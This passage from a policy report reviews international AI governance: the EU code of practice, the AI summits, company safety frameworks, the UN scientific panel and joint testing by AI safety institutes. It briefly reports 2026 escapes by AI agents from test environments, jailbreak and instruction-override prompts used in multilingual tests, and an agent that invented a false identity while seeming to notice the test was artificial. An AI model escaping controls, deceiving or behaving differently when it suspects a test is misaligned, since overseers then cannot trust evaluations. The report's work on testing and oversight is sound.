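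Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, signed the chief executives' letter asking for a delay, and by 17 July his company had also signed the code. A company can consistently ask for a delay and prepare to comply in case it doesn't get one. The episode suggests that governments shouldn't take a request for more time as proof that a company can't meet the date.

Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. This was legally wrong, because the code was voluntary and companies had to follow the same law whether or not they signed. But the administration was partly right in practice, because the Commission had made refusing to sign quite unattractive.

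Civil society groups pressed in the opposite direction and had less access. The AI Office invited model providers, as the main group that would have to use the code, to special workshops with the chairs, and promised the other participants minutes. Caroli and Uuk accept that this made sense but complain that civil society had no equivalent. In March the chairs announced plans for extra workshops with civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), but only one round of drafting was left. Members of the European Parliament also warned the Commission not to weaken the code further. In July the leaders of the Parliament's working group on the Act welcomed the finished text.

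The European Commission rejected a pause in July 2025, saying that the legal deadlines would stand. It also denied that the code went too far, saying it added no obligations to those in the Act. Changing the law's start date would have required new legislation, but the Commission made concessions on matters it could decide itself, such as how strictly to treat signatories in the first year. It was also willing to discuss when companies would have to implement the code, and suggested the end of the year.

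### Who signed, and what they have done since

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet 2025, Euronews). Anthropic and Mistral AI also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

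By September 2026 the list of signatories was shorter. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's official page for the code, then listed 21 full signatories and xAI. Some companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that don't make general-purpose models. The change matters little for safety because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still on the list. Meta and the Chinese companies' refusal to sign matters more. They have the same legal duties, but the AI Office has to work out how each of them is meeting those duties, with few staff to do it.

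The AI Office also leads a task force to help signatories apply the code consistently. According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it first met at the end of January 2026, more than six months after the code came out.

Much less is known about whether signatories keep their promises. By early December 2026, the Commission had published no assessment of how well any signatory was following the code. The outside evidence is thin and mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in the code to report serious incidents, yet the Commission learned of some of the 2026 escapes by AI agents from the press. That doesn't prove either company broke the code, since the Commission hasn't said which escapes it learned of this way or whether the companies had to report them.

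The incidents do show why the code's coverage of early development is important. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to testing, but signatories of the safety chapter have agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. However, they need to complete the full assessment only before putting the model on the market, and until then they can largely rely on lighter checks, such as automated tests, at points they choose. A company that used a powerful model internally for months could comply with the code by doing little more than these checks, unless the results gave it reason to look harder.

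Updating the code could be slow too. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, and companies then have to decide whether to sign the new version. The July 2025 text still applied in September 2026, although AI capabilities had doubled several times in between. The AI Office can propose updates sooner, and a second edition should take less time than the first because the working methods and basic text already exist, though this hasn't been tested yet.

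### The code on marking AI-generated content

The Commission has since published another voluntary code under the Act, for a simpler problem. From 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI systems must mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and organisations that use such systems must label deepfakes. The code explains how to comply. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), describes several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. OpenAI, for example, combines content credentials, which record where a file came from, with an invisible watermark called SynthID.

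The European Commission published the final code on marking and labelling AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies had seven and a half weeks before the duties applied, compared with a little over three weeks for the general-purpose code. The marking code was published 22.5 months after the Act entered into force, and the general-purpose code 11.5 months after. The 22.5 months include time before drafting began, so that figure is only an upper limit on how long the drafting took.

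CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, while press coverage in August put the number at more than 180. Roughly half were small or recently founded. The providers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and those that signed as users of AI included Getty Images, Lufthansa and the jeweller Bulgari.

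Signatory counts are a misleading way to compare the two codes. The marking code has almost nine times as many signatories as the general-purpose one, but thousands of organisations use generative AI while few build general-purpose models, and labelling a picture costs much less than assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Meta is a more useful comparison because it signed the marking code after refusing the general-purpose one. It apparently had no objection to voluntary EU codes as such, so its earlier refusal probably had more to do with that code's contents.

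The grace periods also differ. Under the marking rules, providers had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. New systems and organisations labelling deepfakes had to comply from the first day. The Commission planned two task forces for signatories from September. Because the grace period for older systems ran until December, it was too early to tell whether signing had changed what companies did.

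## The AI summits: how fast pledges were made and kept

The EU took 49 weeks to write a code explaining a law it had already passed. Governments at the AI summits have agreed on texts much faster, partly because no court can fine them for breaking what they sign. Some of the pledges that governments and companies made there had deadlines, and outsiders have since checked who kept them, so the summits are a good place to compare how fast pledges are made with how fast they are carried out.

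### Four summits

Rishi Sunak announced the first summit in June 2023, less than five months before it took place at Bletchley Park. The British government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, eight weeks ahead. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the opening day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) describes a text of about 1,300 words. The signatories recognised that frontier AI posed serious risks and promised to study them together. Since they agreed on the first day, their officials must have settled the wording beforehand.

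Several participants also thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested requiring developers to prove some models safe before releasing them, or having governments test models early in training. The chair recorded that participants would return to these ideas in South Korea and France, but no later summit turned any of them into an agreement between governments.

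South Korea was supposed to host the second summit within six months and held it only about three weeks late, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The event was smaller, and the leaders met online. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties to the leaders' declaration. They also signed a statement on cooperation in safety science, which led to the Network.

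*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that on the second day ministers from 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared thresholds for when a frontier model's capabilities could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign. Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, counted only 20 national governments at the event, so either her count was incomplete or some countries signed without attending.

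The French summit slipped further. The organisers at Bletchley had expected it about a year later, but it took place fifteen months later, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India co-chaired it. ThePrint, an Indian news site, counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories of the final statement, while Climate Action, which organises sustainability events, counted 61 countries, probably because some signed late. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and paid too little attention to national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his Paris speech.

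The EU's approval of the Paris statement shows how quickly governments can agree to a non-binding text. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that on 5 February officials asked member states to agree, extended the deadline twice, and had unanimous approval by the evening of 6 February. The same governments had spent 31.5 months negotiating the AI Act. The Paris statement did not contain the risk thresholds that ministers had aimed for in Seoul.

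India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), left the number of countries blank. India announced 88 endorsements, and Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists the United States, China, the EU and Britain among them. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, in the Indian online encyclopedia Vikaspedia, later gave the total as 91. Both totals include international organisations, so they are not directly comparable with the number of countries that signed in Paris.

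| Summit | Dates | Months since the previous one | Who endorsed the main texts | Major AI powers that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | – | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | 6.5 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | 8.5 | 58 to 61 countries, the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain |
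| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | 12 | 88 countries and organisations, later 91 | None |

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The gap between summits is now almost twice as long as it was between the first two, while the doubling time of AI capabilities has shrunk to a few months. A government that wanted to raise an urgent problem in March 2026 would have had to wait about a year for the next summit or find another forum.

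### From safety to investment

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit, and the programmes changed accordingly. In the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories included safety as one aim among several, alongside bridging digital divides and making faster progress on the UN's development goals. At the same summit, the head of the International Energy Agency announced an observatory on the electricity needs of AI. In New Delhi, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, participants endorsed voluntary principles under seven headings, including access to AI and trust in it.

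The hosts had reasonable grounds for this. Most countries have no frontier developer, so a summit about testing a few American companies' models gives them little to do. AI will still affect their people, and they want a share of its benefits. India's guiding principle for the declaration was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Fortune reports that many people hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, so that the benefits would not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. The British chair had recorded similar worries at Bletchley, where participants pointed out that developing countries would be greatly affected by a technology they could hardly afford to build.

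Critics objected that the summits were moving away from the one subject that needed an international meeting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency because the technology was advancing so fast. By contrast, Sundar Pichai of Google said in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Fortune judged the New Delhi summit strong on investment, which its headline put at $200 billion, but weaker on binding commitments.

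Four summits are too few to show whether asking for less attracts more signatures, because a change of president or host can easily outweigh the effect of the wording. Three of the summits fit that pattern. China signed a general declaration at Bletchley and then stayed out of a more specific one in Seoul, and about 90 countries and organisations endorsed voluntary principles in New Delhi. But in Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a mild statement. The change of government in Washington three weeks before the summit probably explains the American refusal better than anything in the text.

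However, the critics have a strong case on substance. More signatories would help to coordinate AI development if signing committed them to something, such as admitting inspectors, but a government that endorses voluntary principles can still do as it likes. The investment agenda kept the United States and China at the same event in 2026, which has some diplomatic value, but it did not make either country's AI development easier to check.

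### The testing pledge

At Bletchley, several governments and companies agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. They reached the agreement in one day of talks, after officials had prepared it. The countries promised to develop their own evaluation capacity "depending on their circumstances", and the companies promised to support independent testing of their next models. The chair's summary sets no deadline for any of this.

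Almost six months later, in late April 2024, three of four major developers had not yet given the UK institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul spoke for themselves.

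The pledge took a year to produce a publicly visible result, the joint British and American test of November 2024. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since a company can't hand over its next model until it has built one. But the pledge was also vague enough that each company could decide when it had to comply.

### The Seoul commitments

The organisers of the Seoul summit learned from this and set a deadline. On the first day, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, just under nine months later. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presented the commitments as a world first because Chinese and Emirati companies had signed alongside American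 ones.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has the full text. The companies had to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless they reduced them
- explain how they chose the thresholds, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one
- describe how they would keep risks below the thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so.

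They could change their approach as the science developed, but had to explain their reasons publicly. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Some companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates OpenAI's to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to May 2024, the month of the summit. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, followed in July. Four months after the summit, that paper counted only these four, although Naver, a South Korean internet company, had also published a framework in mid-2024. Most of the other companies did not publish theirs until the last few days before the Paris summit.

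An early version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, contains 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and names Nvidia among the companies that had not yet produced one. Nvidia had published one by March 2025, according to a comparison of the frameworks by METR (2025), so it was at most seven weeks late. METR also counted four companies that had joined the original 16, bringing the total to 20.

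The table shows what each of the 20 did. The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or have worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' management of AI risks.

| Company | Framework published | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% |
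| Naver | Mid-2024 | 10% |
| Magic (joined later) | July 2024 | 11% |
| G42 | By the Paris summit | 24% |
| Meta | By the Paris summit | 21% |
| Amazon | By the Paris summit | 18% |
| Microsoft | By the Paris summit | 18% |
| Cohere | By the Paris summit | 8% |
| xAI | Draft by the Paris summit, final version in August 2025 | 16% |
| Nvidia (joined later) | By March 2025 | 16% |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing practices | – |
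| Samsung | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices | – |
| Inflection AI | Not by December 2025 | – |
| Mistral AI | Not by December 2025 | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Not by December 2025 | – |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Not by December 2025 | – |
| 01.AI (joined later) | Not by December 2025 | – |
| Minimax (joined later) | Not by December 2025 | – |

Ten of the original 16 companies had published something by the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. The companies that joined later deserve more leniency, because the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), did not list them until 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, though they may have agreed earlier.

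A company could publish on time and still fall short of its pledge. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most signatories had not done everything they promised. It named Meta and xAI, which had both published a document, and Mistral, which had not.

The deadline seems to have worked on the companies that were willing to comply. Six of the frameworks, counting xAI's draft, came out shortly before Paris, and it is hard to think of another reason for so many to publish then. Some companies would probably have written one anyway, since Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had already published looser safety policies before Bletchley. But the deadline had no visible effect on companies that missed it by more than a few weeks. METR listed 12 frameworks in March 2025, and Stelling and colleagues still found only 12 at the end of the year, with the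 same six companies missing.

Inflection AI had published a safety policy before Bletchley, and in Seoul its co-founder Reid Hoffman said the company looked forward to discussing its framework in France. It never published that framework. Mistral didn't publish one either, even though the summit where the frameworks were due took place in its home city. It later signed the EU code of practice, under which it would have to give the AI Office a safety framework if it had a model posing systemic risk. The public, to whom Mistral made its promise in Seoul, might still not see that framework.

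### What the frameworks promised

Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary account of it. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked the scores for consistency. The median company scored 18%.

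This looks worse than it is, because AI companies have had only a few years to develop risk management, while airlines have had decades. The more informative figure is 54%, the score a company would get by matching the best existing framework on every criterion. At least one company had already committed to each of these practices in writing, so the typical signatory could have tripled its score by copying its competitors' commitments.

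The frameworks were weakest on the parts that would matter most in an emergency. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, although the signatories had agreed in Seoul that it should be possible to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and few frameworks made clear who inside the company would decide. Readers therefore couldn't tell from most frameworks what the company would do if a model turned out to be dangerous.

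The study measured what companies wrote, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score. They rank Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made more explicit commitments, while assessments that count research and test reports put Google DeepMind well ahead.

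xAI's behaviour in 2025 shows why written thresholds need someone outside the company to watch over them. Its draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose results in cyber evaluations exceeded those limits, and in August it published a final framework from which it had removed them. xAI also released the model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had promised to share such results. No official body had the job of checking, so the only consequence was criticism.

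### How the promises have changed

By July 2026 the frameworks were longer, but four companies had weakened or dropped their central promise, which was to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found this at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers also found improvements in detail. Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models to the risks it covers, and Meta had described its threat scenarios more fully.

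Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when the third version of its framework replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow if others don't. This came 21 months after Seoul and a year after the Paris deadline. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they give reasons, so a new version is not in itself a breach. But this one is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stay above the threshold, because that promise made no exception for competitors' actions.

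The companies have a serious argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world gets the same dangerous capability from a worse source. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has specified what would trigger a pause or who would judge compliance.

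On the first day of the Seoul summit, the companies announced a promise that each would stop on its own, which required no new institution. The promise that has replaced it depends on an international body that can verify what companies in rival countries are doing. Nobody has built such a body, and doing so could take years.

The institute behind the index campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades. The index's factual findings are easier to check than its grades. One is that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework more than a year after the deadline. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral said that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That may be a fair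 complaint about the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework, since Meta published one while it was releasing open-weight models.

Laws have begun to give the frameworks some force. Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU code requires a similar document from its signatories. The Seoul commitments probably made such laws easier to write because legislators could refer to policies that companies already had. But a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, so it is important for the law to specify what a framework must contain.

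### Two scientific bodies

Governments kept one Bletchley promise on time, which was to produce a report on the state of the science. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report, now called the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. In Seoul, governments looked forward to the next edition in time for the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

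The United Nations took longer to set up a similar body. The Secretary-General created an advisory body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They still had to negotiate its mandate, and the General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

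The table applies the same milestones to both bodies and gives lags in months from each announcement.

| Milestone | International AI Safety Report | Lag | UN scientific panel | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 November 2023 | 0 | 22 September 2024 | 0 |
| Money or legal basis | Commissioned by 2 November 2023 | 0 | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| Head appointed | By 2 November 2023 | 0 | After the members' appointment in February 2026 | More than 16.5 |
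| Experts in post | By May 2024 | At most 6.5 | February 2026 | 16.5 |
| First product | May 2024 | 6.5 | Due July 2026 | 21.5 if on time |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 15 | – | – |

The UN's effort and Bengio's began within days of each other in the autumn of 2023, if the UN's advisory body counts as its start. The UN took about 28 months from then to appoint its experts and planned to have a first report after about 32. Bengio's group produced an interim report in less than seven months. Counting from the September 2024 commitment makes the UN look faster, but leaves out the year its advisory body spent working out what to recommend.

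Most of the difference comes from who had to agree. A single British department commissioned the report and chose its chair, and the UK institute has provided the secretariat. Other governments named representatives to an advisory panel but did not have to approve a mandate first. At the UN, every member state could take part in negotiating the panel's size, selection rules and subject matter, and agreeing on these was the difficult part. Once the General Assembly had passed the resolution, the UN chose the panel's members in five and a half months, which is quick for an organisation with 193 member states.

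The UN panel took longer to set up, but its membership is broader. Britain chose who attended the Bletchley summit, where 28 countries and the EU were represented, and most of the world had no say in the report's terms. The UN resolution requires the panel's members to be balanced by region and gender, with no more than two from the same country or institution. A government in Africa or Latin America might doubt a report commissioned in London, but it has less reason to dismiss one from a panel it helped create. The UN panel also doesn't depend on a single government's continued interest, whereas a British minister could presumably stop funding the report's secretariat.

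The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, voted against, as did Paraguay. The Bletchley route had American and Chinese support from the first day, although it required very little of either country. The UN limited its panel to non-military AI and asked it for findings that were relevant to policy but not prescriptive. States distrust each other most over military AI, so an agreement to slow down would probably have to deal with it.

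Neither body can examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Both mainly assess evidence that other people have produced, so they needed no laboratories or testing staff, and Bengio's group could start quickly. Their speed is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to set up an inspectorate. It is better evidence of how soon governments could have a shared account of the risks to argue from, and six and a half months is encouraging for that purpose.

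The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The UN scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Axios reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told a UN conference on AI in Geneva on 6 July that this might be the last generation able to decide how people and machines live together. The Dialogue gives countries that are not part of the summits a regular place to respond to such warnings, but it cannot make decisions that bind them.

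## The international network of AI safety institutes: how soon joint work appeared

The Seoul summit in May 2024 also started a body that does technical work. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that their institutes would form a network. If governments ever agree to limit what AI systems can do, testers in different countries will need to run the same test on the same model and get the same result. The network's members have practised this three times.

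The statement committed its signatories to little. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, it set no specific goals and did not indicate who would lead or how members would vote. Membership was also unsettled: Germany and Italy signed in Seoul, but neither was among the ten members by September, when Kenya filled the last place.

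The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the US institute as chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment as the three topics. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content, but each funded its own projects. The Network had no secretariat or common budget, and members still had to discuss how to govern it and how often to meet.

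The table gives the lags in months, to the nearest half month.

| Step | Date | From the Seoul statement | From the first meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | 21 May 2024 | 0 | −6 |
| First meeting and first joint test results | 20 November 2024 | 6 | 0 |
| Second joint test, first results | 10 February 2025 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Third joint test | 17 July 2025 | 14 | 8 |
| New name, UK becomes coordinator | by 9 December 2025 | at most 18.5 | at most 12.5 |
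| Paper on consensus and open questions | 13 February 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| First best practice guidance | by 24 July 2026 | at most 26 | at most 20 |

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the network's new name on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego the week before. Some accounts incorrectly date the name to February 2026, when the consensus paper came out.

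The network's members went from a vague statement to a joint test in six months, which is quick. They could do this because they already had staff and testing software and chose a model that anyone could download. They ran the test before their first meeting, in San Francisco, so a timeline that starts at that meeting leaves out the preparation.

### Three joint tests

Only the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first test. In October and November 2024 they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks: school maths problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and questions in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models. But the aim was to learn how to test together, and the teams' experts met every week to do so.

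For the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and logs, and found that their software extracted the answer from the model's response in different ways and allowed responses of different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The British score was 94.8%.

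Debugging could not remove the differences in the reading test. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's test and 77.5 in Singapore's, both with basic instructions. It scored 82.7 in the test run by the American team, which had spent extra time improving its prompts. All three scores are valid, because a tester may want to know either how a model performs with little help or how well it can perform at its best. But if a treaty had set a limit of 80 on this test, the model would have been over the limit on the American score and under it on the British one. An agreement that limits capabilities would therefore have to specify prompts and settings as well as a maximum score.

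Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise. Members published the first results on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Telugu and Kiswahili. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or violations of intellectual property, and others tried to override the model's instructions. An AI grader and human reviewers judged whether each response was acceptable.

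In the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), an average of 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards usually worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of these attempts acceptably.

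The AI grader was not reliable enough to use alone. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. A common mistake was accepting a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice.

Differences in law caused another problem. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses by the rules that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse. One such prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. Countries with different laws can't simply translate a test of whether a model helps people break the law.

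The second exercise also had a cyber part, in which the UK institute ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on a large set of prompts from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. Within three months of the first test in November, the members had learned to agree on prompts before they started, and reviewing the results took less time.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls it the Network's largest so far. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. These tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a fake search function, so they could do no real damage.

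*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. These low rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to work its tools. Some of the tools broke because translators had changed a name in the task but not in the code. Some agents also seemed to notice that the setting was artificial. One invented a false identity for an official application and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

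The UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests. They gave two open models the same hacking tasks under the same conditions, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could use produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate what the agents could do. The summary mistakenly says that Model F got worse when testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes responses more random. According to Seah and colleagues, it was Model E that got worse.

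The US institute does not appear among the participants in the third exercise, although the cyber testers used software it had written. Japan AISI counts ten countries in its notice about the second and third exercises, so the American role is uncertain. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which covers the Network's work up to July 2026, mentions no fourth exercise. None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model, so the members have not shown that they can carry out such a test together, which is the work that would matter most in an emergency.

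### What the guidance contains

In February 2026 the Network published eight points its members agreed on, most of them general. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agree that evaluations need a clear purpose, that others should be able to repeat them, and that policymakers should be able to understand the main findings. The members left five questions open, including what testers should keep secret and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

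More detailed guidance followed about five months later, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It takes them through four stages:

- defining what they want to find out and choosing suitable benchmarks
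- choosing settings and scoring rules that make results comparable
- adjusting prompts to get the best measure of what a model can do
- running the tests, keeping logs and finding errors.

The advice on settings, scoring and debugging is specific enough to be useful, and deals with the same problems that gave three institutes different maths scores in 2024. But according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers only existing tests that software can score, and does not explain how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, evaluations of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't.

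The most serious omission is agents, because they caused the escapes from test environments in 2026. The Network had published an exercise on agents a year before the guidance came out, and UK AISI says it will pay particular attention to them in its next guidance. Starting with simple benchmarks was reasonable because members agreed more about those, but by the time the guidance was published, governments were worried about much more advanced systems than it covered.

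The Network has no staff of its own, so by a strict definition it can't reach working capacity. But using its members' staff, it ran a joint test within six months and agreed on detailed practices after 26 months. The later date is the better measure of its progress as a coordinating body, because the members ran the tests mainly to find common practices.

### What slowed the joint work

CSIS reported in late 2024 that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, while two members, Kenya and Australia, hadn't yet said whether they would create one. A few members therefore did most of the work. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the instructions for the human reviewers and analysed the results. Most of the others reviewed responses in one to three languages. This was a sensible way to include small teams, but the Network could work only as fast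 as two or three institutes that also had duties at home.

For the first year, nobody was mainly responsible for turning test results into agreed guidance. The UK became coordinator in December 2025, and the guidance was ready seven and a half months later. The UK's appointment probably helped, but members could also build on a draft of NIST AI 800-2, which the US institute had released by February 2026. NIST describes the draft as preliminary best practices for automated benchmarks. Without it, the Network would probably have taken longer.

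Different legal powers made sharing information harder. The EU's AI Office is the only member that enforces a law on developers. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the institutes by the Centre for Future Generations, suggested that this could make it harder to win companies' trust. A developer that voluntarily shows the British testers a weakness may not want them to pass it to an office that helps the Commission impose fines. CSIS also warned that the law might prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models.

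The institutes could avoid this problem in joint tests by using models that were already public, but they still faced it when deciding what to publish. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold data that could help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyber attack or jailbreak a model. A foreign government may therefore be unable to check the findings that matter most to it.

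American priorities also changed. In their 2024 joint mission statement, the members promised to help countries "at all stages of development" share in the benefits of AI. By February 2026, the US institute's stated aims in the Network were to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The institute also said it would continue to advocate for US interests there. Other members presumably advocate for their own interests too, if less openly, but the American aims left less room for joint work on safety.

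### The case for doing less

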